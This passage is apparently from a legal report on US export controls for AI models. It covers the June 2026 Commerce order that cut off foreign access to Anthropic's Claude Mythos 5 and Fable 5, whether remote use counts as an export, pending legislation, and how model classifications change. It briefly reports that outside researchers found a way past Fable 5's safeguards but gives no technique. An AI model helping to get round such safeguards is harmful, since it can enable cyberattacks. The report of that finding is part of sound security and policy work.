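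The government would also have to explain its own terminology, because BIS classified weights as technology, which the EAR define as information. A challenger would certainly cite that definition to argue that weights are speech, although a regulatory label does not settle a constitutional question. BIS would presumably respond, as it does for encryption software, that it controls weights because of what they can do and not because of their informational value.

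Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case for protecting AI outputs, based on Americans' right to receive information and developers' editorial control over training data, a model's objectives and its guardrails. The argument concerns outputs, but the point about editorial control could extend to weights, since they result from those choices. The right to receive information would matter more for a ban on publication than for an ordinary export license, because a ban on posting the weights would also keep the model from Americans, while a license for a sale to Chile would not.

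No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights were speech, and would have few drawbacks beyond somewhat slower licensing.

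*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, is a model for such protections. The Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly and to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, with a prompt decision by a judge. A similar system for weights would give BIS a short deadline and make it justify a refusal. Under an is-informed letter, by contrast, the license requirement takes effect immediately and the company has to challenge it afterwards.

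## The June 2026 license order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement by letter, without putting either model on the CCL. It withdrew the requirement before a court could rule on it, so its legality is still unresolved. The hardest legal question is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export.

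### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing software, and released Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's chatbot passed certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and had approved its release.

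Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", one that BIS grants for particular transactions, before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement applied to every destination and to any "foreign person" wherever located, and it included deemed exports. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that it would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

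US citizens and permanent residents could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that evening. LBC (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the government might need some of those researchers to fix the problem it was worried about. By contrast, BIS's 4E091 had not restricted access to models over the internet and had exempted most foreign employees.

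Talks went on almost daily for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick dropped the license requirement for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He kept the right to change the list "at any time." A listed company's American staff had never needed an exemption, so the practical benefit was that nobody had to sort the company's staff by nationality any more.

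Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Who uses which model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, either model | No license | No license | No license |
| Foreign customer, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |
| Foreign employee of a listed organization, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
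| Foreign employee of Anthropic, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |

Read literally, the second letter let a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic still needed a license to let the same engineer use Fable 5, even though Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

In the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. DW reports that under the letter's terms, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Steptoe reports that it also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff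 and computing power for joint research. The company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

It is unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke these promises. BIS can attach conditions to a license, and a company that ignores them violates the EAR. But Lutnick removed the license requirement, so there was no license to attach conditions to. The obvious remedy would be another letter reimposing the requirement.

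### The dispute over how dangerous Fable 5 was

Commerce has not published a detailed explanation. In the June 12 letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Almost a week later, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still given no official reason.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarizes. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards, one that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon." In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

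Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards, and it expected that someone would eventually find a much broader way around them. It argued that if one narrow failure were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones. The two accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first, and the public record does not settle the question.

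Anthropic's best argument was that other public models could do the same things. It tested the tasks in the Amazon report on less capable models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all could reproduce the most serious result. It named eight of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 did not deny them any capability shown in the report.

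Anthropic's comparison is a strong answer to the report but a weaker one to the government's wider worry, because it covers only the tasks that the Amazon researchers tried. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so an attacker who got further past its safeguards would gain much more than from Haiku. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and outsiders cannot check it against the report, which is not public.

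Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If both statements are accurate, CAISI was probably not concerned about weak safeguards. It may have thought the underlying model was too capable for any safeguards to be enough, but it has published nothing to confirm this.

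Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar orders against comparable models, and some observers suspected retaliation. The suspicion is understandable, but OpenAI's experience weakens it somewhat. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of partners at the government's request, although nobody has reported an is-informed letter in that case.

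### How a letter can control an unlisted item

Part 744 of the EAR restricts transactions based on who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Some of its sections let BIS tell a company individually, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions need a license. These sections can apply to anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so BIS does not have to classify the item or find an entry that describes it.

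Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licenses for sales to particular customers in China that might be involved in weapons programs. BIS keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was broader than those letters because it restricted access for every foreign person in the world.

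To be valid, the order needed an item subject to the EAR, a legal power that covered the situation, and a transaction that counts as an export, reexport or transfer. The weights fairly easily qualify as an item subject to the EAR because Anthropic had not published them. But Lutnick's letter named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" without mentioning weights. Mayer Brown observes that if the order controls the models themselves, it would be the first time Commerce has treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

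The distinction matters because the two products share an underlying model. If the item is the weights, Lutnick's second letter dropped the license requirement for listed partners when the weights were called Mythos 5 but kept it when the same weights were called Fable 5. The letters make more sense if Commerce was regulating each product as a whole, including the filters around the weights. But then part of what it regulated was a running service, and the EAR cover only commodities, software and technology.

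Commerce apparently did not use 4E091, which was still formally on the CCL. Even if BIS had begun to enforce it, the entry would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5 over the internet.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on § 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a license for "specific" exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis, but the Harvard Law Review criticizes the letter for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

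The bigger difficulty is that the order applies a rule about certain countries to all countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. It is also strange to describe every export to every recipient as "specific exports".

Commerce could defend the order's breadth by arguing that an order limited to a few countries might have been easy to evade. Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. A Chinese intelligence officer could use Fable 5 through an account that seems to belong to a Canadian, without the delivery address that a chip smuggler needs. This argument has some force for ordinary customers, but it does not explain why the order included Anthropic's foreign employees, whose nationality the company presumably knows, or why it left out Americans, whose accounts an intelligence service could use just as easily.

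Lutnick's other ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is not tied to particular countries. One example it gives of an interim control is informing a person of a license requirement, so Commerce can impose one by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

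The weak point here is the procedure required before the letter could be sent. The power covers technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational, and the statute requires an interagency process with public notice to identify them. Four members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed that process before treating these models as an emerging technology. Nothing public suggests that it had, and the three days between the release and the letter would hardly have been enough time. Commerce could argue that it relied on an earlier finding about AI in general, but it has not said so.

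Lutnick may have cited both provisions because § 744.22(b) looks too narrow for a worldwide order, while the emerging-technology power normally involves a slower procedure. Combining them is unlikely to cure either problem. Both also apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so neither helps Commerce if a customer who logs in to a model has not received an export.

### Is remote use an export?

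Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to explain an error message. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of technology. Commerce has to fit such access into a definition written for things that people send, carry or reveal.

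Anthropic has sent the developer no part of the model, so the model's answer is not an export in the ordinary sense of "sending or taking" an item out of the United States. It could only count as a "release", a term BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the Harvard Law Review discusses. Merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology, because in neither case does the foreign person learn the technology itself. The developer in Toronto learns why a program crashed, but the answer does not disclose the model's weights, architecture or source code.

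An Anthropic engineer who can open the files containing the weights is in a different position. If weights are technology, giving a Canadian engineer that access is much closer to a textbook deemed export, and no theory about the internet is needed. An order limited to employees with that access would have had a stronger legal basis, but it would not have addressed the reported problem, which concerned what customers could get Fable 5 to do.

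BIS's cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the developer in Toronto, who receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown reads them as covering deemed exports too. All three opinions predate today's language models, and Commerce could argue that a model differs from a hosted payroll program because a user can learn from it how to do something dangerous. But the opinions depend on what the user receives, and someone using a model on a server in Virginia does not receive the model, however capable it is.

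According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce would likely reply by pointing to distillation, which Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of practicing on its models. On this view, anyone who can query the model can eventually obtain something like it, so access amounts to release.

The essay counters with an analogy to object code. An engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question a deemed export.

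The analogy is persuasive for a Canadian in Seattle but less so for one in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending a compiled program to Toronto is an ordinary export of software. A simpler objection to the distillation theory applies in both cities. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to different weights, so even a laboratory that distills Fable 5 successfully has not received Fable 5, the item named in Lutnick's letter. At most, the risk of distillation seems to justify restricting customers who send enormous numbers of questions, not cutting off someone who wants help with an error message.

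Commerce might have done better to regulate the models' answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer can itself be controlled technology, which avoids the argument about release because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's order applied to the models, not to any category of answers, and the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not identify any controlled items that such answers would help someone develop. Answers the models have not yet written are also a clear case of "potential access."

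The government could instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already restrict some cloud services. However, IEEPA limits the government's power to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review considers this route even legally weaker than the one Commerce took.

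BIS's November 2026 rule suggests that the agency has not fully adopted the theory behind the June order. The rule was meant to address remote computing, but according to Morrison Foerster, it controls the chips in the data centers, not the remote access itself. If BIS believed that remote access was already an export, it could have required licenses for that access directly.

### The Remote Access Security Act

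A bill before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), would resolve much of this argument in Commerce's favor. It would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the 2018 export control act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

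Under that definition, Commerce could regulate the developer in Toronto, because the weights in Virginia are an item and the developer accesses them through a network. It could also regulate a Canadian logging in from Seattle, because the user only has to be in a different place from the item, not in a different country.

The bill would also let the Secretary inform individual companies of license requirements for remote access. Commerce could then send a letter like the one of June 12 without having to argue about "release". Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned regulations on remote access, but the committees could not veto them. A letter to a single company might not count as a regulation, so this requirement could easily fail to cover a future letter like the one to Anthropic.

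The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. It then went to the Senate banking committee, which already had a Senate version. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced that version in December 2025 as S. 3519, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* page. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed the House bill in committee in August 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have acted on it since. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

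Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, because the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That inference is fair but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act, introduced on June 26, also argued that existing controls do not adequately address foreign adversaries renting American chips through the cloud. Their milder remedy would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

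### Congress asks for an explanation

Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two members of Congress from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with 12 questions. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether Commerce had held other public models to the same standard. They also asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, what the company would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

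They asked for a reply by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published one, though it sent Anthropic the second letter that day.

At a House budget hearing in July, Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. A member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm them, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

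His answer about interagency review may be enough for § 744.22(b), which BIS has long administered through letters. But the four members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology under the 2018 act, which is a separate requirement. BIS's usual practice with letters does not show that the agency can skip that process.

Kessler also suggested that the order would influence other developers, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June 2 executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. Kessler, answering a Republican member, said he did not think more regulation "equates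 to more national security."

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

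TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and that its developers worked remotely from Canada. Having developers in Canada probably helped Legion's case. The government could have told a purely American customer that Lutnick's letter did not restrict it, and that its complaint was with Anthropic for shutting off everyone. Legion's Canadian developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had cut off only the users the letter covered.

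According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and IEEPA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were protected informational materials, and that every frontier model could do what had worried the government. The argument about powers was the most promising. The 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging agency decisions, so a court might never have examined whether the order was reasonable. It could still have asked whether Congress had given Commerce any authority over remote access.

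Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, before the judge had ruled. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying that the case was "never just about Legion", but by then Legion had regained access to the model and the order was no longer in effect.

Anthropic itself does not appear to have sued over the order. It negotiated and had both models back online within three weeks, probably sooner than a court would have reached a final judgment. Another developer with a popular model offline would have the same reason to negotiate, so courts may not rule on remote access until Commerce refuses to lift an order.

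## Why a classification changes between purchase, deployment and upgrade

Over 18 days, Commerce's letters of June 2026 made three changes to who could use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but neither model's classification changed. A company that rechecks only the ECCN, or only its own model, will miss changes that can stop a delivery.

### Five causes of change

| What happens | Can the ECCN change? | Can the license requirement change? |
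|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the item | Yes | Yes, if the new ECCN has different controls |
| BIS amends the list | Yes | Yes |
| A stronger open model moves a relative threshold | Under 4E091, yes. No entry for models works this way now | Under 4E091, yes |
| The item gets a new location, owner, user or use | No | Yes |
| BIS sends a letter | No | Yes |

Merging can alter a model, as further training does, but with hardly any computation. A developer merges two models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 8×10²⁵ operations, then makes two private versions, one for law and one for medicine, using another 1.2×10²⁵ operations for each. Each version has a total of 9.2×10²⁵ operations, below the threshold of ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights.

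The entry counted later training too, and a technical note said not to count any operation twice. If the developer merges the two versions, the merged model's total would therefore be 8×10²⁵ plus 2.4×10²⁵, or 1.04×10²⁶, which is above the threshold. The developer could object that averaging weights is not training, and the entry did not mention merging. Counting both versions' training still seems the better reading, because the merged weights came from all of it.

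Adding new tools usually doesn't change the classification of a model's weights. For example, if a vendor adds an exploit-writing tool to its agent framework, the framework might move from EAR99 to 4D004, but the model it calls keeps its classification.

An amendment to the list can change a model's classification even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a closed model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations in 2024 and kept on a server in Virginia would have gone from EAR99 to 4E091 in January 2025 and back to EAR99 in November 2026.

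BIS can also change the rules that apply to an entry without changing the entry itself. In November 2023 it began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued a year later, states that it had not. The chips' ECCNs stayed the same throughout, so an exporter who checked only the classification would not have known that the license requirement was in doubt.

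Note 2 to 4E091 exempted closed models below a relative threshold. That threshold could only rise, so a new open model could remove a closed model from the entry but never add one.

A change in the transaction does not change the ECCN. Suppose a French shipping company had received 4E091 weights at its data center in Chile under License Exception AIA, which depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. If a company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates then bought the shipping company, the weights would still be 4E091 and still be in Chile, but the developer could not use AIA to send the next version. It is less clear whether the takeover itself would have been a transfer that needed a license, because the same legal entity would still hold the weights.

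A letter is the fastest of these changes and the hardest to plan for. It can also leave unclear whether an upgraded product is covered. Commerce's June letter named two products, so if Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 and given it a new version number, lawyers could have argued about whether the requirement applied to the new version. BIS could have settled the question with a second letter.

### A timeline under 4E091

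Suppose 4E091 were in force and the Seattle firm from the earlier example had a much larger model to sell to the Chilean shipping company. The firm keeps the weights private, and training the model took 9×10²⁵ operations. Matching the best published model would take 7×10²⁵ operations, which is the Note 2 number.

The firm delivers version 1 to Chile. It is below 10²⁶ operations, so 4E091 does not cover it.

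Six months later the firm trains the model further, using another 2×10²⁵ operations. This brings the total for version 2 to 1.1×10²⁶ operations, so it falls under 4E091. The buyer has its headquarters in Chile, so the firm cannot use License Exception AIA and has to apply for a license, which faces a presumption of denial. The customer can keep using version 1, because training a new version in Seattle does not alter the copy in Chile.

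Then another developer publishes an open-weight model exactly as capable as version 2. This doesn't automatically remove version 2 from the entry, because the note in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule compares numbers of operations. Version 2 leaves the entry only if the best published methods would need more than 1.1×10²⁶ operations to match the open model.

Whether version 2 is still controlled depends on whether the Seattle firm trains more efficiently than published methods allow. If reaching the same capability with published methods would take 1.4×10²⁶ operations, version 2 is not controlled. If it would take only 10²⁶, version 2 remains controlled, and the firm needs a license to send Chile a model no better than one the customer can download. BIS believed that the leading closed developers did train more efficiently, so version 2 would probably be released from control, though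 equal capability alone would not be enough to release it.

The firm also has to show that the exclusion applies, and without published guidance it would have to wait for a BIS ruling. The model could therefore stop being covered by the entry before the firm could safely ship it.

Assume that BIS accepts 1.4×10²⁶ as the new number. The firm sends version 2 and starts on version 3, which takes another 4×10²⁵ operations.

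| Event | Model's total | Note 2 number | Under 4E091 | Law of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 delivered | 9×10²⁵ | 7×10²⁵ | Outside | EAR99 |
| Version 2 finished | 1.1×10²⁶ | 7×10²⁵ | Inside | EAR99 |
| Equally capable open model published | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.4×10²⁶ | Outside | EAR99 |
| Version 3 finished | 1.5×10²⁶ | 1.4×10²⁶ | Inside | EAR99 |

The customer would get each upgrade only after the public had something about as good. This delay was more or less BIS's purpose in imposing the control, but for a shipping company that wants help with invoices, it is an annoyance with little security benefit.

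If version 1 had been an open-weight model that the firm had downloaded, the same upgrade would have needed no license under 4E091. Under Note 1, a company could add up to 2.5×10²⁵ operations to a published model without bringing the result under that entry.

### The same timeline in December 2026

Without 4E091, all three versions are EAR99 unless another entry describes them. The firm does not need to count operations to classify each version, and the open model does not affect its exports. The firm can probably send each upgrade to Chile without a license.

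The firm still has to check the customer and the use each time. If the shipping company came under the control of a Chinese military contractor between versions 1 and 2, the weights would stay EAR99, but the firm might need a license for version 2. If the firm trained version 3 specifically to write exploits, it would have to consider the entries on intrusion software. BIS could also send the firm a letter at any stage.

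The present law is simpler for the firm, but the firm's status is not necessarily more stable. Under 4E091, the firm could anticipate a change because it knew how many operations it had used in training and could follow the open models. It has no comparable way to predict a letter from BIS.

### Copies already abroad

The copy of version 1 on the shipping company's server is still a US-origin item, so the EAR still apply to it. Sending the weights to an affiliate in Peru would be a reexport, and giving them to another Chilean company would be a transfer, even if no American took part. Whether either step needs a license depends on the rules in force on the day it happens, not the rules that applied when the weights left Seattle.

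Suppose 4E091 were in force and BIS lowered its threshold to 8×10²⁵ operations after the delivery. The entry would then cover Version 1, which is already in Chile. The change would not by itself require the company to return its copy. The company could keep running it in the same place for the same purpose, because that is not an export, reexport or transfer, but it would need permission to move it to Peru.

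The 2025 rule had a saving clause, which let shipments finish under the old rules if they were "en route aboard a carrier" on May 15, 2025, under actual orders, and arrived by June 16. This makes sense for chips sent by ship, but it would have done little for weights sent over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, so almost no transfers would have been under way on May 15.

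The clause also did not cover deliveries that had not started. From May 2025, a developer that had signed a contract in 2024 to supply three years of upgrades would still have needed a license or License Exception AIA for any version classified under 4E091.

If an item reached its foreign owner unlawfully, the owner can break the law even without moving it. The EAR's tenth general prohibition, in § 736.2, forbids people to use, store or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

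BIS addressed this problem for chips in guidance in May 2026. Some data centers may have received chips without the license that BIS said it had required since 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require these data centers to stop using, storing or servicing the chips. BIS can change this with another notice, so it gives little protection to an operator planning several years ahead.

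### Whether an upgrade is a new export

Sending new weights to Chile is a new export, so the firm has to classify the file it is sending and check the customer and use again, even if the customer paid for the upgrade years earlier. Updating a model that stays on a server in Virginia sends no weights abroad, although the June order shows that Commerce may treat access to the updated model as subject to licensing.

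The firm might instead send a patch containing only the differences between the old weights and the new ones, which the customer would add to version 1 to get version 2. BIS would almost certainly have treated the patch as controlled under 4E091. The entry covered "any value learned during training", and the differences come from the training that produced version 2. The firm could have argued that the patch was not a model, since nobody can run a list of differences, but accepting that argument would have let any developer export a small first version and send the rest as patches.

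The customer could also do the extra training itself. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 2×10²⁵ operations would take about 5,800 chips running for 100 days. The resulting model would be classified under 4E091 even though it had never crossed a border. Using it in the same data center would not have required a license for the weights, but sending it elsewhere would have, under BIS's rule for models trained abroad. Whether the customer was allowed to use the chips for that training would have been a separate question.

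BIS has looser rules for minor software updates. Under § 740.13(c) of the EAR, a company that has lawfully exported a program can send the same customer a bug fix without a new license, provided the fix does not improve what the program can do. Under § 740.17, a new version of an encryption product that BIS has already classified generally does not need another classification request if the encryption is unchanged. The Seattle firm may be able to use these provisions for its serving program. They are less suited to new weights, because BIS has called weights technology and developers usually train new ones to make the model more capable.

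### A data center whose customers change

Under the chip rule of November 19, 2026, a license requirement can arise long after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid the controls on physical shipments.

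Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a license to supply a data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data center starts serving such customers above that threshold after the chips arrive, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

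A hypothetical data center in Norway has 5,000 chips rated at 4,800 units each, all rented to European companies. The operator then rents 2,000 chips to a company headquartered in Shanghai, which comes to 9.6 million units and is below the threshold. A few months later, the customer wants to increase its rental to 3,000 chips, or 14.4 million units. The operator needs a license before it agrees, even though the chips are still in Norway and still classified as 3A090.

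The operator could not avoid the requirement by placing half the chips at a second site if the sites share resources and work as one, because the rule counts linked data centers together. The operator also could not argue that the American chips are only a small part of a foreign-made server, because the usual de minimis rule does not apply.

Whether the operator needs a license also depends on what the customer does with the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Shanghai company could rent all 3,000 chips to recommend products without the operator needing a license, but the operator would need one if the company used them to train a language model. The operator has to know who owns its customers and roughly what they are running to tell whether it needs a license.

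Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that those without a license will "face future export restrictions", which could be serious for a business that regularly replaces its chips. BIS will review applications case by case, and a cautious operator would apply early and prepare for a refusal.

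An application could also draw attention to an operator's past business. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave such companies remote access. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so the rule may change, but the 90-day period has already begun.

BIS can also impose continuing duties through an individual license. The Federal Register (2026) policy on certain chip sales to China and Macau calls for an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It also calls for the recipient to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones, which has to continue for as long as people log in.

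The rule does not cover model weights, but it can affect a company that uses them. Suppose the Chilean shipping company runs its EAR99 model in a rented foreign data center. If the operator loses its supply of American chips because of another tenant, the shipping company may have to move its model. Moving the weights to another country is a reexport, which the company has to check.

### What suppliers and buyers do about it

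A supplier's most useful precaution is to treat every release as a separate item with its own record. The record should identify the exact files, the version they came from, the training data and computation, and the safeguards and tools supplied with the weights. It should also give the classification, the reasons for it, and who received the release. The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years, and a developer may release dozens of versions in that time.

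The operation count is worth recording even though no CCL entry currently depends on it. If a future entry did, a developer without a record would have to reconstruct the count from old training logs and include any computation used to generate synthetic data.

The supplier should classify a release before sending it, and review the classification when BIS amends the rules or the customer changes. Its engineers know about new training, but the customer is the first to know about a takeover, a new data center or a new group of users. A contract can require the customer to report these changes in advance and to ask before moving the weights.

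The contract should also allow for interruptions. A supplier that promises upgrades by a fixed date will want the right to withhold one while it waits for a license, and to suspend access at once if BIS sends a letter. The buyer will want notice where the law permits it, a refund for the lost period, and a right to end the contract if the suspension lasts. If the buyer has its own copy of an older version, the contract should let it keep using that copy while an upgrade is on hold.

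Customers who had only remote access to Fable 5 had no such copy when Anthropic cut them off in June 2026. Few appear to have described publicly how they coped. The nearest thing to a firsthand account is Legion LegalTech's complaint against the government. Legion was asking for urgent relief, so it had good reason to describe the damage in strong terms, but the complaint shows how much the small company depended on a model that was two weeks old.

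In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that could call the two models, including sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Employees who never opened Anthropic's chatbot might still have been using Fable 5 through one of these tools. The firm also suggested finding out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, directly or through such tools.

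One risk is automatic upgrading. A customer's software often requests a model by an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. When the provider does this, the customer starts using a different model without deciding to. If the new model needs a license and the old one did not, the change could immediately create a legal problem. A company can avoid this by naming the exact version in its software and reviewing each upgrade first, though it will then get improvements and security fixes later.

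Fallback settings need the same review. Many systems send a request to a second model if the first does not answer, and a company that removes Fable 5 from its main settings might leave it in the backup list. Greenberg Traurig also recommended checking whether an outside vendor could still send requests to a suspended model, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced it.

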